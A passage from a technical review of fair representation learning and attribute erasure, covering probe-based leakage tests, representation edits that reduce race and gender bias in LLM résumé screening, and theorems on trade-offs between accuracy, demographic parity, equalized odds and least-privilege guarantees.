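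Whether a probe scores near chance depends on the type of probe. In a simplified version of Obliviator with one training step, neural-network probes did no better than guessing, but a support vector machine, another type of classifier, scored about 80%. Akbari and colleagues therefore report the highest score from ten probes. Simai and colleagues found a smaller discrepancy with their own method. On tweets with equal numbers from each dialect, one kind of neural network identified the dialect 52.9% of the time and a nearest-neighbour classifier 57.3%. By the formula for balanced accuracy, a hostile user could use the latter classifier's 57.3% accuracy to create a gap of about 0.15 between the groups.

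They also tested directly whether the representations were independent of the attribute. With samples of 1,000 tweets, the test never detected dependence. With 5,000, it detected dependence in 13 of 20 samples on one dataset and 10 of 20 on another. So the attribute is much harder to detect than before, but the representations still contain some information about it.

Some edits are also reversible. Simai and colleagues examined methods that shift or rescale representations so that the groups' statistics match. One such method, applied to a language model's representations of toxic and non-toxic prompts, lowered a probe's accuracy at telling them apart from 86.8% to 71.3%. Running the formula backwards, which someone who knows it can do, raised the accuracy to 84.9%. Projections such as LEACE can't be reversed this way because they permanently discard at least one dimension.

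### Does erasure cost less on more capable models?

Akbari and colleagues ran Obliviator on representations from four language models. The trade-off between erasing gender and keeping information about profession was about the same for GPT-2 as for BERT. On two newer models, LLaMA-3.2-1B and DeepSeek-7B, Obliviator kept more information about profession at each level of erasure. With profession labels available, fully erasing gender from DeepSeek's representations reduced accuracy on profession only mildly. Akbari and colleagues suggest that more capable models separate gender from profession more cleanly, and that the loss seen with BERT reflects what that model learned rather than an unavoidable link between the two.

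However, the finding rests on only four models, which differ in more than capability. DeepSeek's representations have 4,096 dimensions and BERT's have 768, and this difference alone may make the two attributes easier to separate. Later measurements support the finding only in part. When Simai and colleagues ran Obliviator at similar levels of leakage, accuracy on profession was between 56% and 61% with BERT and between roughly 50% and 70% with DeepSeek. Their own method lowered accuracy by about 6.5 points with BERT and 8.5 with DeepSeek. The newer models also start from higher accuracy, so they can end up ahead even when erasure lowers their accuracy by as much. How far any method could reduce this loss depends on how closely the attribute and the task are related in the data, which sets a limit on perfect erasure.

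### Language models that screen job applicants

Employers have begun to use language models to decide whom to interview. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks tested leading models of that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, as well as several models with downloadable weights. Earlier studies had suggested that telling a model not to discriminate was enough to remove racial and gender bias, but they used simple prompts with little detail about the job.

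Karvonen and Marks added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Bias then returned despite the anti-bias instructions, with interview rates differing by up to 12 percentage points. Where it appeared, it consistently favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

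The models also became biased when only subtle cues, such as college affiliation, indicated a candidate's group. A college where most students are Black is a proxy for race, so deleting names from applications would not solve the problem. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias.

Editing the models' internal representations worked much better than instructions. Karvonen and Marks used a simple synthetic dataset to find directions associated with race and gender. While the model processed an application, they then set its component along each direction to a fixed value, the same for every candidate. For a direction v of length 1 and a reference point m, an edit of this kind is:

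z′ = z − (v · z) v + (v · m) v

The last term distinguishes this edit from a plain projection, which would set the component to zero. Zero may be far from any value the model normally produces, and later layers could then behave unpredictably. The edit reduced the differences in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points in every setting, and usually to below 1, while largely preserving the models' general performance. It requires access to the model's internals, so an employer who can only send prompts to a commercial model cannot use it.

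### Correcting decisions while the attribute remains

Editing the representations along a few directions nearly equalized the interview rates, even though a nonlinear probe could almost certainly still recover race and gender. This is possible because a decision depends on only part of a representation. Once training ends, a model keeps using the features it learned, so it does not learn to get the attribute from other features when an edit removes the ones it used.

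Akbari and colleagues measured how predictions of whether tweets were happy or sad changed as they gradually erased the race associated with the dialect. In one version of the data, both dialects were equally common among happy and sad tweets. In another, African-American English made up 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones.

| Probe for race | Sentiment accuracy, balanced data | Parity gap, balanced data | Sentiment accuracy, skewed data | Parity gap, skewed data |
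|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 75.4% | 0.108 | 72.4% | 0.375 |
| 75% | 75.3% | 0.067 | 70.4% | 0.229 |
| 65% | 74.8% | 0.028 | 64.1% | 0.020 |
| 55% | 74.5% | 0.024 | 57.8% | 0.067 |

In both versions, the demographic parity gap had almost closed by the time the probe's accuracy fell to 65%. If the groups are equal in size, a hostile user could still use such a representation to create a gap of 0.30, but the sentiment classifier did not. On the skewed data, further erasure lowered the sentiment classifier's accuracy by another 6 points, and the gap grew slightly.

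The results on the biographies were similar. Saillenfest and Lemberger trained new nonlinear classifiers to predict profession after erasing gender, and measured the gap between men's and women's true positive rates in each profession. Without erasure, the typical gap was 0.156. Keeping 350 dimensions reduced it to 0.104 and lowered accuracy from 79.5% to 72.7%. Keeping only 50 reduced the gap to 0.082, but accuracy fell to 54.1%.

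Retraining the classifier can undo part of the correction. When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE and kept the existing profession classifier, the same kind of gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier on the edited representations, its accuracy rose only from 77.3% to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158, reversing about two thirds of the improvement. LEACE had equalized the average representations of men and women overall, but not within each profession, so the new classifier could probably still use the differences within professions.

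An employer who edits a model and then makes no further changes can therefore correct most of the model's bias and check the result by comparing interview rates. A credit bureau that sends edited records to a bank has less control, because the bank will train its own classifier on them. The developer of a language model with downloadable weights also has less control. An edit made while the model runs is not part of those weights, so anyone who has a copy can leave it out.

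## What removing an attribute costs in accuracy and fairness

If one group repays loans more often than the other, the credit bureau cannot hide the protected attribute perfectly without losing some information about repayment. How much it loses depends mainly on the difference between the groups' repayment rates.

### A minimum error for the two groups together

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a lower limit on the errors of any classifier that satisfies demographic parity. Let π₀ and π₁ be the base rates, and let e₀ and e₁ be the share of each group that the classifier gets wrong. Then:

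e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|

Suppose that 50% of group 0 and 30% of group 1 would repay a loan, and that a bank approves the same share r of each group.

1. A group's error rate is at least the difference between its base rate and its approval rate. If 50 of 100 applicants would repay and the bank approves only 40, it turns away at least 10 repayers. So e₀ ≥ |π₀ − r| and e₁ ≥ |π₁ − r|.
2. Since r is the same for both groups, its distances from the two base rates add up to at least the distance between them. So e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − r| + |r − π₁| ≥ |π₀ − π₁|.

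The two error rates therefore add up to at least 20%, so at least one group has an error rate of 10% or more. A bank that could identify every repayer would have a 10% error rate in both groups if it approved 40% of each. If it approved 50% of each, it would make no mistakes in group 0 but would be wrong about 20% of group 1. Better data or a better encoder cannot lower the 20% minimum, because the proof uses only the base rates and the approval rate.

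A low overall error rate can hide a high error rate in a small group. If group 1 makes up 5% of applicants, a 20% error rate in that group adds only one percentage point to the overall rate.

The limit vanishes when the base rates are equal. It also falls if the bank allows a gap Δ between the two approval rates:

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁| − Δ

When Δ equals the difference in base rates, as it does for a perfect predictor, the right-hand side is zero.

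The limit applies to a classifier's total errors, so a classifier that already makes many mistakes may be able to move towards parity without making many more. Zhao and Gordon tested this on Adult, an American census dataset on income that Zemel's group had also used. In it, 31% of men and 11% of women earned at least $50,000. An ordinary network's error rates for men and women added up to 0.275, and its demographic parity gap was 0.189. Training with an adversary cut the gap to 0.032 and raised the summed error rate only to 0.295, probably because the network mostly changed its predictions for borderline cases. Multiplying the adversary's weight by ten cut the gap only slightly further, to 0.028, but raised the summed error rate to 0.360.

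### How much information can survive

A second limit concerns the information that remains in the representation. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives it for the case where Z reveals nothing at all about A:

I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

H(X | A) is the uncertainty about a person's record that remains once their group is known. The proof rearranges the equation behind Moyer's information penalty, which holds because the encoder computes Z from X alone:

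I(Z; X) = I(Z; A) + I(Z; X | A)

Perfect erasure makes the first term on the right zero, and the second is at most H(X | A) = H(X) − I(X; A). The encoder must therefore discard at least as much information as the record contained about the group.

Suppose the groups are equal in size and each record is just a postcode. Group 0 lives only in postcodes P and Q, and group 1 only in R and S. If 75% of group 0 live in P and 75% of group 1 live in R, the encoder can give P and R one code and Q and S another. The postcode carried 1.81 bits of information and the code carries 0.81, so the encoder has lost only the one bit that identified the group.

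If group 1 is instead split evenly between R and S, merging the postcodes in pairs leaks the group, but the encoder can still hide it by choosing some codes at random. The last three columns show what share of the group lives in each postcode and receives each code.

| Postcode | Group | Share of group | Code 1 | Code 2 | Code 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Q | 0 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
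| R | 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| S | 1 | 50% | 0% | 25% | 25% |

In both groups, 50% of people receive code 1, 25% code 2 and 25% code 3, so knowing the code doesn't help anyone guess the group. Anyone who knows a person's group can work out their postcode from the code. This is the condition for reaching the limit, which is 0.91 bits here. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* states that the limit cannot be reached unless the groups' probabilities are rearrangements of each other. This example is an exception, because an encoder that uses randomness and an extra code can reach the limit.

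For an attribute with two values, the limit requires losing at most one bit of a full credit record that may contain dozens. But the number of bits is a poor guide to usefulness. A bank that receives code 1 cannot tell P from R, so the remaining information is of little use to it if people in P usually repay and people in R usually default.

Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks*, proved a limit for a specific task:

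I(Z; Y) ≤ I(Z; A) + H(Y | A)

If the attribute determines the task label, H(Y | A) is zero, and a representation that hides the attribute can contain nothing about the task. Li and colleagues created this situation by training networks to recognise blond hair from celebrity photographs that showed only women with blond hair and men without it. On a test set with equal numbers of every combination of sex and hair colour, six removal methods were between 63% and 67% accurate, against 66% for an ordinary network. None of them reduced the estimated information about sex by more than 4%. The networks could not tell hair colour from sex in the training photographs, so a method that removed one would have removed the other too.

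### Why the fairness criteria conflict

Definitions of fairness also conflict when base rates differ between groups. Kleinberg and colleagues proved this for calibrated scores. Zhao and Gordon recount a related result for yes-or-no decisions, which Alexandra Chouldechova published in 2017. Predictive rate parity requires approved applicants to repay at the same rate in both groups, and requires the same of rejected applicants. If base rates differ, only a perfect classifier can satisfy both predictive rate parity and equalized odds.

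Suppose the bank again approves 90% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in each group, but now 50% of group 0 and 30% of group 1 repay. Out of 100 applicants in group 0, it approves 45 repayers and 10 defaulters. Out of 100 in group 1, it approves 27 repayers and 14 defaulters. The decisions satisfy equalized odds, but 82% of the approved applicants in group 0 will repay, compared with 66% in group 1.

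The approval rates, 55% and 41%, differ too. In general, if t is the true positive rate and f the false positive rate in both groups, the bank approves a share π₀t + (1 − π₀)f of group 0 and π₁t + (1 − π₁)f of group 1. The difference is:

(π₀ − π₁)(t − f)

Marginal invariance makes this difference zero for every classifier that uses Z. When the base rates differ, t must then equal f, so the bank approves defaulters as readily as repayers. Therefore, under marginal invariance, any classifier that approves repayers and defaulters at different rates violates equalized odds. For example, the bank that approves 40% of each group turns away 10 of the 50 repayers in group 0 but none of the 30 in group 1, where it also lends to 10 defaulters.

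Marginal invariance also rules out calibration. It gives both groups the same average score, while calibration requires each group's average score to equal that group's base rate.

Class-conditional invariance avoids the conflict with equalized odds because it compares only people with the same task label. Approval rates may then differ between groups, but by no more than the base rates do, because the gap in approval rates equals the gap in base rates multiplied by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which is never larger than 1. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) proved this in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* and showed that the minimum error also vanishes, so a perfect predictor is again possible.

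Class-conditional invariance is also more stable than marginal invariance when the population changes. Suppose the bank expands into a region where a larger share of group 1 repays, but repayers and defaulters otherwise look the same as before. If the groups' representations matched among repayers and among defaulters, they will still match. Marginal invariance can fail, because each group's overall distribution mixes its repayers and defaulters, and the proportions in group 1 have changed.

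Parikh and colleagues tested this by training encoders on data with equal base rates, then making the base rates increasingly different in the test data. With marginal invariance, the demographic parity gap rose from 0.02 to 0.19. With class-conditional invariance, the equalized-odds gap stayed small, falling from 0.05 to 0.03, but the demographic parity gap grew to 0.32.

### Both kinds of invariance on seven tasks

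The proofs apply to perfect invariance, which real encoders only approach. Parikh and colleagues tested such encoders on the same five tabular datasets and two X-ray tasks on which they had probed ordinary models. The protected attribute was sex or race, except in the data on American communities, where it was whether the share of Black residents was above the median. They trained one version of normalizing flows for marginal invariance and another for class-conditional invariance.

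To make the conflict visible, they removed half of the positive cases from the group with the lower base rate. In the Adult data, this meant deleting half of the high-earning women, which left base rates of 6% for women and 31% for men. Each cell in the table shows the AUC on the main task, then the equalized-odds gap, both averaged over three training runs.

| Task | Ordinary model | Marginal invariance | Class-conditional invariance |
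|---|---|---|---|
| High income (Adult) | 0.89, 0.28 | 0.79, 0.40 | 0.86, 0.08 |
| High-level job (Dutch census) | 0.90, 0.05 | 0.71, 0.31 | 0.89, 0.03 |
| Violent crime (communities) | 0.85, 0.20 | 0.67, 0.28 | 0.85, 0.28 |
| Credit default (Taiwan) | 0.75, 0.08 | 0.68, 0.14 | 0.75, 0.01 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 0.71, 0.15 | 0.64, 0.11 | 0.69, 0.04 |
| Fluid in the lungs (X-ray) | 0.84, 0.10 | 0.83, 0.05 | 0.83, 0.02 |
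| Enlarged heart (X-ray) | 0.85, 0.09 | 0.84, 0.05 | 0.84, 0.01 |

As its definition implies, marginal invariance reduced the demographic parity gap, which fell to between 0.01 and 0.05 on every task, from 0.40 on Adult and 0.30 on the Dutch census. But AUC fell by 0.07 to 0.19 on the five tabular datasets, and the equalized-odds gap grew on four of them.

It also distorted the scores. On Adult, the average score for women was 12 percentage points higher than the share of women who had high incomes, and the average for men was 11 points too low. The ordinary model's average for women was off by about one point.

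On COMPAS and the X-rays, however, marginal invariance reduced the equalized-odds gap. This is consistent with the proof, which shows that a useful classifier cannot have a zero gap under perfect marginal invariance, but not that the gap must grow. The tests for fluid in the lungs suggest an explanation. The equalized-odds gap was 0.09 with little pressure to hide sex, 0.02 at medium pressure and 0.05 at the highest. The class-conditional networks, which came closest to equalized odds, had a parity gap of about 0.05. The ordinary network's parity gap was 0.15, so reducing it at first brought the network closer to equalized odds. The highest pressure reduced the parity gap too far, to 0.01.

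An encoder that removes only some of the information about the attribute can therefore improve fairness by this measure even where removing all of it would reduce fairness. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found benefits from invariance partly because the methods in those studies had failed to achieve it.

The Adult result also depends on the cut-off score. Parikh's team chose a cut-off that balances the two kinds of error. At a cut-off of 0.5, the equalized-odds gap was 0.39 for the ordinary model and 0.06 under marginal invariance, the reverse of the result in the table. But at that cut-off, the marginal model predicted a high income for very few people, and its accuracy of 78% was close to the 77% or so it would have reached by predicting a low income for everyone.

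The class-conditional results look much better. The AUC stayed within 0.03 of the ordinary model's on every task, and the equalized-odds gap shrank on every dataset except the communities data, which has only 400 test records. But some of the figures need checking, because the paper's appendix lists individual class-conditional runs on Adult with gaps of 0.41 to 0.48, which cannot average to the 0.08 in the main results. The individual runs on the Dutch, Taiwanese and COMPAS data also have larger gaps than the main results. These discrepancies make the size of the improvement uncertain, but they do not affect the argument that class-conditional invariance leads to equalized odds.

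Making only the final score independent of an attribute lowers accuracy less than making the whole representation independent of it. On the Dutch data, removing dependence on sex lowered the AUC from 0.90 to 0.81 when applied to the score and to 0.71 when applied to the representation. The score still had an equalized-odds gap of 0.26, because independence and equalized odds conflict for scores as well as for representations.

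### What class-conditional invariance still hides

Class-conditional invariance requires people with the same task label to have the same distribution of representations in each group, but the groups can differ in ways that matter even among those people. Suppose that 20% of the sick patients in group 0 have a severe form of a disease, compared with 50% in group 1. An encoder that records severity violates class-conditional invariance because the distribution of sick patients' representations then differs between the groups.

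The encoder can match the groups by dropping severity, or by giving 30% of group 1's sick patients, all of them severe cases, the code that mild cases receive in group 0. A doctor who sees that code cannot tell how ill the patient is. Parikh and colleagues warn that the aligned representation then hides a real difference in how the disease appears.

A model can also equalize error rates by making predictions worse for the group that had the better ones, which is called levelling down. If it detects 90% of cases in one group and 70% in the other, it can meet the part of equalized odds that requires equal detection rates by detecting 70% in both. This harms patients in the first group and helps nobody. AUC fell only slightly in Parikh's tests, so a large overall loss is unlikely, but overall AUC does not show how the loss was divided between the groups.

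Calibration also worsens, though less than under marginal invariance. On Adult, the class-conditional model's average score for women was 8 points too high. Class-conditional invariance is also not enough for a bureau that wants to stop anyone from inferring the group, because the representation still leaks the attribute through the task label. A probe could predict sex with an AUC of 0.62 on Adult and 0.68 on the Dutch census.

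### Why removal rarely improves predictions

In medicine, people often want more accurate diagnoses for every group rather than equal rates across groups. In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) asked whether removing the protected attribute can help with this. They divided the information in an image into features that the disease causes and features related to the protected attribute. In a photograph of a skin lesion, these might be the lesion and the colour of the surrounding skin.

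They call removal effective if it takes out information about the attribute that ordinary training would have kept, and harmless if it keeps everything useful for diagnosing new patients. They then prove that it cannot be both when the new patients come from the same distribution as the training data:

1. A well-trained ordinary network uses skin colour only if skin colour helps to predict the diagnosis once the lesion is known. If removal is effective, skin colour must therefore be useful in the training data.
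2. If removal is harmless, skin colour must add nothing to the diagnosis of new patients.
3. When both sets of patients come from the same distribution, skin colour cannot be useful in one and useless in the other.

The proof assumes that ordinary networks ignore information they do not need, but real networks often keep it, as Song and Shmatikov's did. An encoder may therefore be able to remove some of the attribute without harm, as the class-conditional results suggest. But this would not improve the best possible predictions, since anyone who has X can compute Z from it and use the same classifier. Jones and colleagues accept that removal might help a network with too little training data by limiting what it can learn.

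Jones and colleagues ran experiments on chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal images. They paired five datasets with different protected attributes to make eleven cases, and trained 660 networks. When the test images resembled the training images, adversarial removal left accuracy about the same or lowered it, for both groups and in all eleven cases. The losses were largest where the attribute was hard to predict from the image. Jones and colleagues suggest that in such images the features that reveal the attribute are more entangled with those needed for the diagnosis.

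Removal is more likely to help when the training data contain a misleading pattern that will be absent at test time. The team created three such patterns by changing half of the positive cases in one group, then tested the networks on unaltered images.

| Change to the training data | Effect of removal on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Blurred the images | Improved for the affected group where the attribute was easy to predict |
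| Deleted the images | Little benefit |
| Labelled the patients as healthy | Little benefit |

Removal made accuracy worse under all three changes where the attribute was hard to predict. A hospital that wants to use removal for this purpose therefore has to know what is wrong with its training data and how the data in use will differ from the training data. Jones and colleagues also point out that a proper test of removal needs unbiased data, and a hospital that had such data could simply train on them.

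The networks in these tests may also have kept some information about the attribute. The team chose settings in which the adversary did no better than always guessing the larger group, but Elazar and Goldberg showed that this is weak evidence of removal.

### When the labels themselves are biased

The losses in accuracy and fairness described so far all depend on the recorded task labels being correct. If the labels are biased, a model can score well by reproducing the bias, and a fairer model will seem less accurate than it is. Jones and colleagues note that ordinary benchmarks have this problem because their training and test data contain the same bias.

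Suppose that half of each group would in fact repay, but the records list 40% of the repayers in group 1 as defaulters. The recorded base rates are then 50% and 30%, as in the example for the minimum error. A bank that approved exactly those who would repay would approve 50% of each group and satisfy demographic parity. Measured against the records, it would be wrong about none of group 0 and 20% of group 1, which is the minimum that Zhao and Gordon derived. But the decisions counted as errors would all be correct, because those applicants would in fact repay.

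Equalized odds offers no protection here, because it would compare the applicants recorded as repayers and leave out the repayers in group 1 whom the records misclassified. Class-conditional invariance has the same weakness, since it relies on the same labels. Demographic parity does not use the labels to judge fairness, which is a reason to prefer it when the difference in base rates comes from recording errors rather than a real difference in repayment.

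This reply shows that accuracy against biased labels is the wrong measure, but not that removing the attribute corrects the bias. Jones and colleagues tested that by relabelling half of one group's sick patients as healthy and measuring accuracy against the correct labels. Removal brought little benefit, though in principle it could have helped. A network that can identify the affected group learns that its sick patients are as likely to be labelled healthy as sick. If the groups have equal numbers of sick patients, a network that cannot tell the groups apart learns from labels that are right for 75% of the sick.

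The choice between marginal and class-conditional invariance therefore depends on why the base rates differ, which cannot be determined from the dataset alone. A lower recorded rate of disease among women might mean that fewer women are ill or that doctors miss more of their cases, and the records could look the same either way. Jones and colleagues leave the judgement to experts who know how the data were produced. A credit bureau that cleans data for several users has to make this judgement separately for each task label, including labels for tasks it does not yet know about.

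## What can be guaranteed about later uses of a representation

Zemel's group hoped that a bureau could clean its data once and know that every later decision based on it would be fair. Whether this is possible depends partly on who uses the data. Lechner and colleagues distinguish three kinds of user, and the representation has to meet a different requirement for each.

| User | What the user wants | What Z must ensure |
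|---|---|---|
| Malicious | To disadvantage one group | Every classifier based on Z is fair |
| Accuracy-driven | The fewest errors, with no interest in fairness | Every classifier with the fewest possible errors is fair |
| Fairness-driven | Decisions that are fair and reasonably accurate | At least one classifier is both |

A malicious bank is the hardest user to guard against, and most papers on fair representations try to guard against it. The main impossibility theorems also concern this user. *Inherent Limitations of Multi-Task Fair Representations* (Lechner and Ben-David, 2022) later stated them more carefully.

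### When the applicants change

Demographic parity compares approval rates among a particular set of people. Lechner and Ben-David prove that no representation Z can guarantee it for every possible set of applicants unless Z is the same for everyone.

1. If Z is not the same for everyone, the bank can use it to approve some people and reject others.
2. Such a rule must approve someone in one group and reject someone in the other. Otherwise everyone in group 0 would get the same decision as everyone in group 1, and the rule would treat all people alike.
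3. Suppose that the next applicants are all like one of these two people, half of them like each. The rule then approves one whole group and rejects the other, which is a gap of 1.

To illustrate the problem, they imagine a bureau whose file contains 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other. A bank branch then receives 80 applications from the first group and 37 from the second. They argue that the ratio that matters for the branch's decisions is 80 to 37, which the bureau could not have known.

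However, group sizes alone do not affect demographic parity, which compares the groups' approval rates. Suppose Z is a single code, H or L, and half of each group in the file has H. If the branch's applicants were random samples from the two groups, a bank that approved everyone with H would on average approve half of each, though in samples this small, chance would typically create a gap of about 10 percentage points. The guarantee fails if the branch attracts different kinds of people from the two groups. If 60 of the 80 applicants from one group have H, but only 10 of the 37 from the other do, the bank approves 75% of the first group and 27% of the second.

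Equalized odds has the same weakness. If a rule approves some repayers in one group and rejects some in the other, a branch may attract only those repayers. The rule's true positive rates at that branch are then 100% for the first group and 0% for the second. Lechner and Ben-David accept that such extreme cases are unlikely in practice, but they expect almost any change in who applies to have some effect on fairness.

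### Two tasks for the same people

Equalized odds raises a further problem even if the population never changes, because it depends on the task label. Suppose the bureau serves a bank, which wants to predict who will repay a loan, and an insurer, which wants to predict who will make a claim. If the groups' base rates differ on at least one of these tasks, no representation can allow perfect predictions of both labels and ensure that every classifier satisfies equalized odds on both tasks. Lechner and Ben-David prove this by comparing the two perfect predictions with each other.

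1. If Z allows perfect predictions of both labels, "will repay" and "will claim" are themselves classifiers based on Z. Each must therefore satisfy equalized odds on the other's task.
2. On the bank's task, this means that the share of repayers who claim must be the same in both groups, and so must the share of defaulters who claim.
3. On the insurer's task, the share of claimants who repay must be the same in both groups, and so must the share of non-claimants who repay.
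4. These shares determine how each group divides into four kinds of people. Suppose that a third of repayers claim, three quarters of defaulters claim, and 40% of claimants repay. Then out of every ten people, two repay and claim, four repay without claiming, three default and claim, and one defaults without claiming. Both groups must divide in this way, so their base rates are equal on both tasks.

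The theorem does not apply to pairs of labels that are always identical or always opposite, such as "will repay" and "will default". It also assumes perfect accuracy and exact fairness, so it does not show how close a representation can come to both.

No representation can guarantee predictive rate parity, even for a single task, if base rates differ between groups. A malicious bank can ignore the representation Z and approve everyone, and the approved applicants in each group then repay at that group's base rate.

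### Why the effect of one feature depends on the others

Lechner and Ben-David show that a feature's effect on fairness depends on which other features are available and on who uses them. This complicates attempts to make data fair by allowing or banning one feature at a time. "Ban the box" policies in the United States, for example, stop employers from using applicants' criminal history in hiring.

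Suppose each record has two yes/no entries. In group 0, half the people have two yeses and half have two noes. In group 1, half have a yes followed by a no, and half have the reverse. Each entry alone reveals nothing about a person's group, because it is a yes for half of each group. The two entries together identify everyone's group, because they match only in group 0. If the same pattern holds among repayers and among defaulters, a malicious bank that sees only one entry cannot violate equalized odds, but one that sees both can violate it completely.

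Adding a feature to a representation may increase the maximum unfairness a malicious user can cause, and never reduces it. A fairness-driven user can ignore the added feature, so adding it never rules out a fair and accurate rule that was possible without it.

An additional feature can lead an accuracy-driven user to narrow or widen the gap between groups' true positive rates. Suppose each group has 100 repayers, and the bank mistakes ten repayers in group 1 for defaulters but none in group 0. A new feature that identifies those ten as repayers closes the gap. But if the bank was also rejecting ten repayers in group 0, both rates were 90%, and the same feature creates a gap by raising group 1's rate to 100%.

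### Hiding everything except the task label

Lechner and Ben-David keep the protected attribute fixed and vary the task, while Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) do the reverse in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*. In their setting, someone sends a representation of a photograph to an online service for one purpose, such as confirming an identity, and wants the service to learn nothing else. The term "least privilege" comes from a rule in computer security that each program should get only the access it needs to do its job.

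The service has to learn the task label Y, so nobody can hide what Y itself reveals. Stadler and colleagues call this the fundamental leakage of the task, and their definition measures only what Z adds to it. A representation satisfies least privilege with parameter γ if, for every attribute S:

P(S guessed correctly from Z and Y) / P(S guessed correctly from Y alone) ≤ 2^γ

With γ = 0, Z adds nothing to what Y reveals. With γ = 1, it can at most double the chance of a correct guess. They measure the usefulness of Z for the task on the same scale:

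usefulness = log₂ [ P(Y guessed correctly from Z) / P(Y guessed correctly without Z) ]

They prove that usefulness cannot exceed γ if every record has some chance of having each label. Suppose half of people have each label and a classifier predicts the label from Z with 90% accuracy. The usefulness is log₂(0.9 / 0.5) = log₂(1.8), or about 0.85 bits. The service's chance of correctly guessing the worst-case attribute must therefore be at least 1.8 times as high with Z and Y as with Y alone.

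The condition on the labels is called a strictly positive posterior:

P(Y = y | X = x) > 0, for every x and y

It is realistic to assume that the record leaves the label uncertain when labels contain errors or are a matter of opinion, such as whether a face is smiling. If the record determines the label Y exactly, the encoder can compute Y and pass on only that, which satisfies least privilege perfectly. If the label is uncertain, the encoder can pass on only a prediction. For example, when a bureau predicts default and the applicant then repays, anyone who knows both facts learns that the record looked risky, which the label alone would not have revealed.

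The proof compares the worst-case attribute with the label.

1. Without knowledge of Y, the largest factor by which Z can improve the guess of any attribute is Σ max P(z | x). The sum runs over the values of Z, and each maximum runs over all records.
2. For someone who already knows Y, the maximum covers only the records that are possible with that label. Under the assumption, every record is possible with every label, so the largest factor stays the same.
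3. The label is also something to guess from Z, so the factor for the label cannot exceed the largest factor.

Stadler and colleagues infer that least privilege allows no more accuracy than local differential privacy. Under that stricter guarantee, the probabilities that any two records produce a given value of Z can differ by at most a fixed factor. But the theorem doesn't establish that the two guarantees limit accuracy equally. With a factor of 1.8, local differential privacy limits accuracy on a balanced label to about 64%, while least privilege allows up to 90%.

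### How bad the worst case is

The worst-case attribute can be very artificial. It is essentially the record's identity, with common records randomly split into rarer variants so that none is easy to guess.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally common records, half with a 90% chance of repayment and half with a 10% chance. One bit, Z, shows which half a record is in. Among people who repay, each low-chance record accounts for 1 in 5,000 and each high-chance record for 9 in 5,000. Splitting each high-chance record into nine random variants gives 5,000 equally likely values. Someone who knows only that a person repaid has a 1 in 5,000 chance of guessing that person's value. Also knowing Z doubles the chance to 1 in 2,500, but few people would worry about that increase.

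The theorem also applies in full when the records almost determine the label. Suppose they determine a balanced label in all but one case in 10,000. The encoder's prediction then adds an average of only about 0.0015 bits to what the label reveals, yet some artificial attribute still becomes twice as easy to guess.

Stadler and colleagues therefore also tested ordinary attributes. They used 13,143 photographs of faces, with labels such as "smiling" and "attractive", and trained a network on each of 12 labels in turn. One adversary then guessed the other attributes from the task label alone, and a second used both the label and the network's representation. The label alone could reveal information about other attributes. "Attractive", for instance, had a correlation of −0.31 with "male", so someone who expected to reveal only the first would also reveal something about the second.

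For every task, the representation improved guesses about at least one other attribute by a larger factor than it improved predictions for the task itself. A network trained to recognise smiles made it easier to tell whether a person was white. The team then used gradient reversal to hide whichever attribute had leaked most. That attribute leaked less, but each time guesses about another attribute still improved by a larger factor than predictions for the task.

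These results show that ordinary attributes leak too, but the factor for the task can be easy to exceed. If 80% of photographs have the same label, even perfect predictions improve on always guessing that label by a factor of only 1.25. Leakage also varied between attributes. On the Adult census data, with a different method of hiding, leakage exceeded the factor for the task for only two of the four attributes tested.

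### What the theorems leave possible

A bureau rarely needs to hide every definable attribute or prepare for every possible set of applicants. Lechner and Ben-David accept that demographic parity is achievable if the bureau knows the distribution of the people concerned. The bureau can then hide a named attribute such as race and limit the demographic parity gap for all tasks at once, because demographic parity is defined without the task label.

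Stadler and colleagues suggest that a better trade-off may be possible if the guarantee covers only attributes that an adversary could realistically identify. The guarantee would then no longer rule out leaks of other attributes.

At about the same time as Lechner's team, Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli studied in *Fair Representation* (2021) what a representation can guarantee if the population stays the same. Suppose Z is independent of A but determines Y. Every classifier based on Z then satisfies equalized odds as well as demographic parity, because the people with a given label are exactly those with certain values of Z, and each of those values is equally common in both groups. Such a Z can exist only when the base rates are equal, so the result does not contradict the two-task theorem.

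Shen and colleagues also proved an approximate version for seven measures of unfairness, which cover demographic parity, equalized odds and a form of calibration. All seven stay small if A is hard to predict from Z but Y is easy to predict from it. The upper bounds on these measures rise in proportion to how far Z falls short of either condition. If base rates differ, Z must fall short of at least one.

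The guarantee does not require the bureau to know the task in advance, but it is useful only for tasks that Z predicts well. For other tasks, the bureau can still limit the demographic parity gap, but a classifier may badly violate equalized odds.

### Certificates for a named attribute

A certificate is an upper limit, calculated from the bureau's data, on the demographic parity gap of every classifier that uses Z. The largest possible gap is 2b − 1, where b is the balanced accuracy of the best possible probe, so the bureau needs an upper limit on b.

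The certificates of fair normalizing flows depend on estimates of how records are distributed in each group. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2023) point out in *FARE* that making such estimates with high confidence requires restrictive assumptions about the data.

FARE avoids the problem with a restricted encoder, which has only a limited number of possible outputs. A decision tree sorts people into cells and gives everyone in a cell the same code. For each code, the best probe guesses the group in which that code is more common, so:

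b = ½ Σ max [ P(z | A = 0), P(z | A = 1) ]

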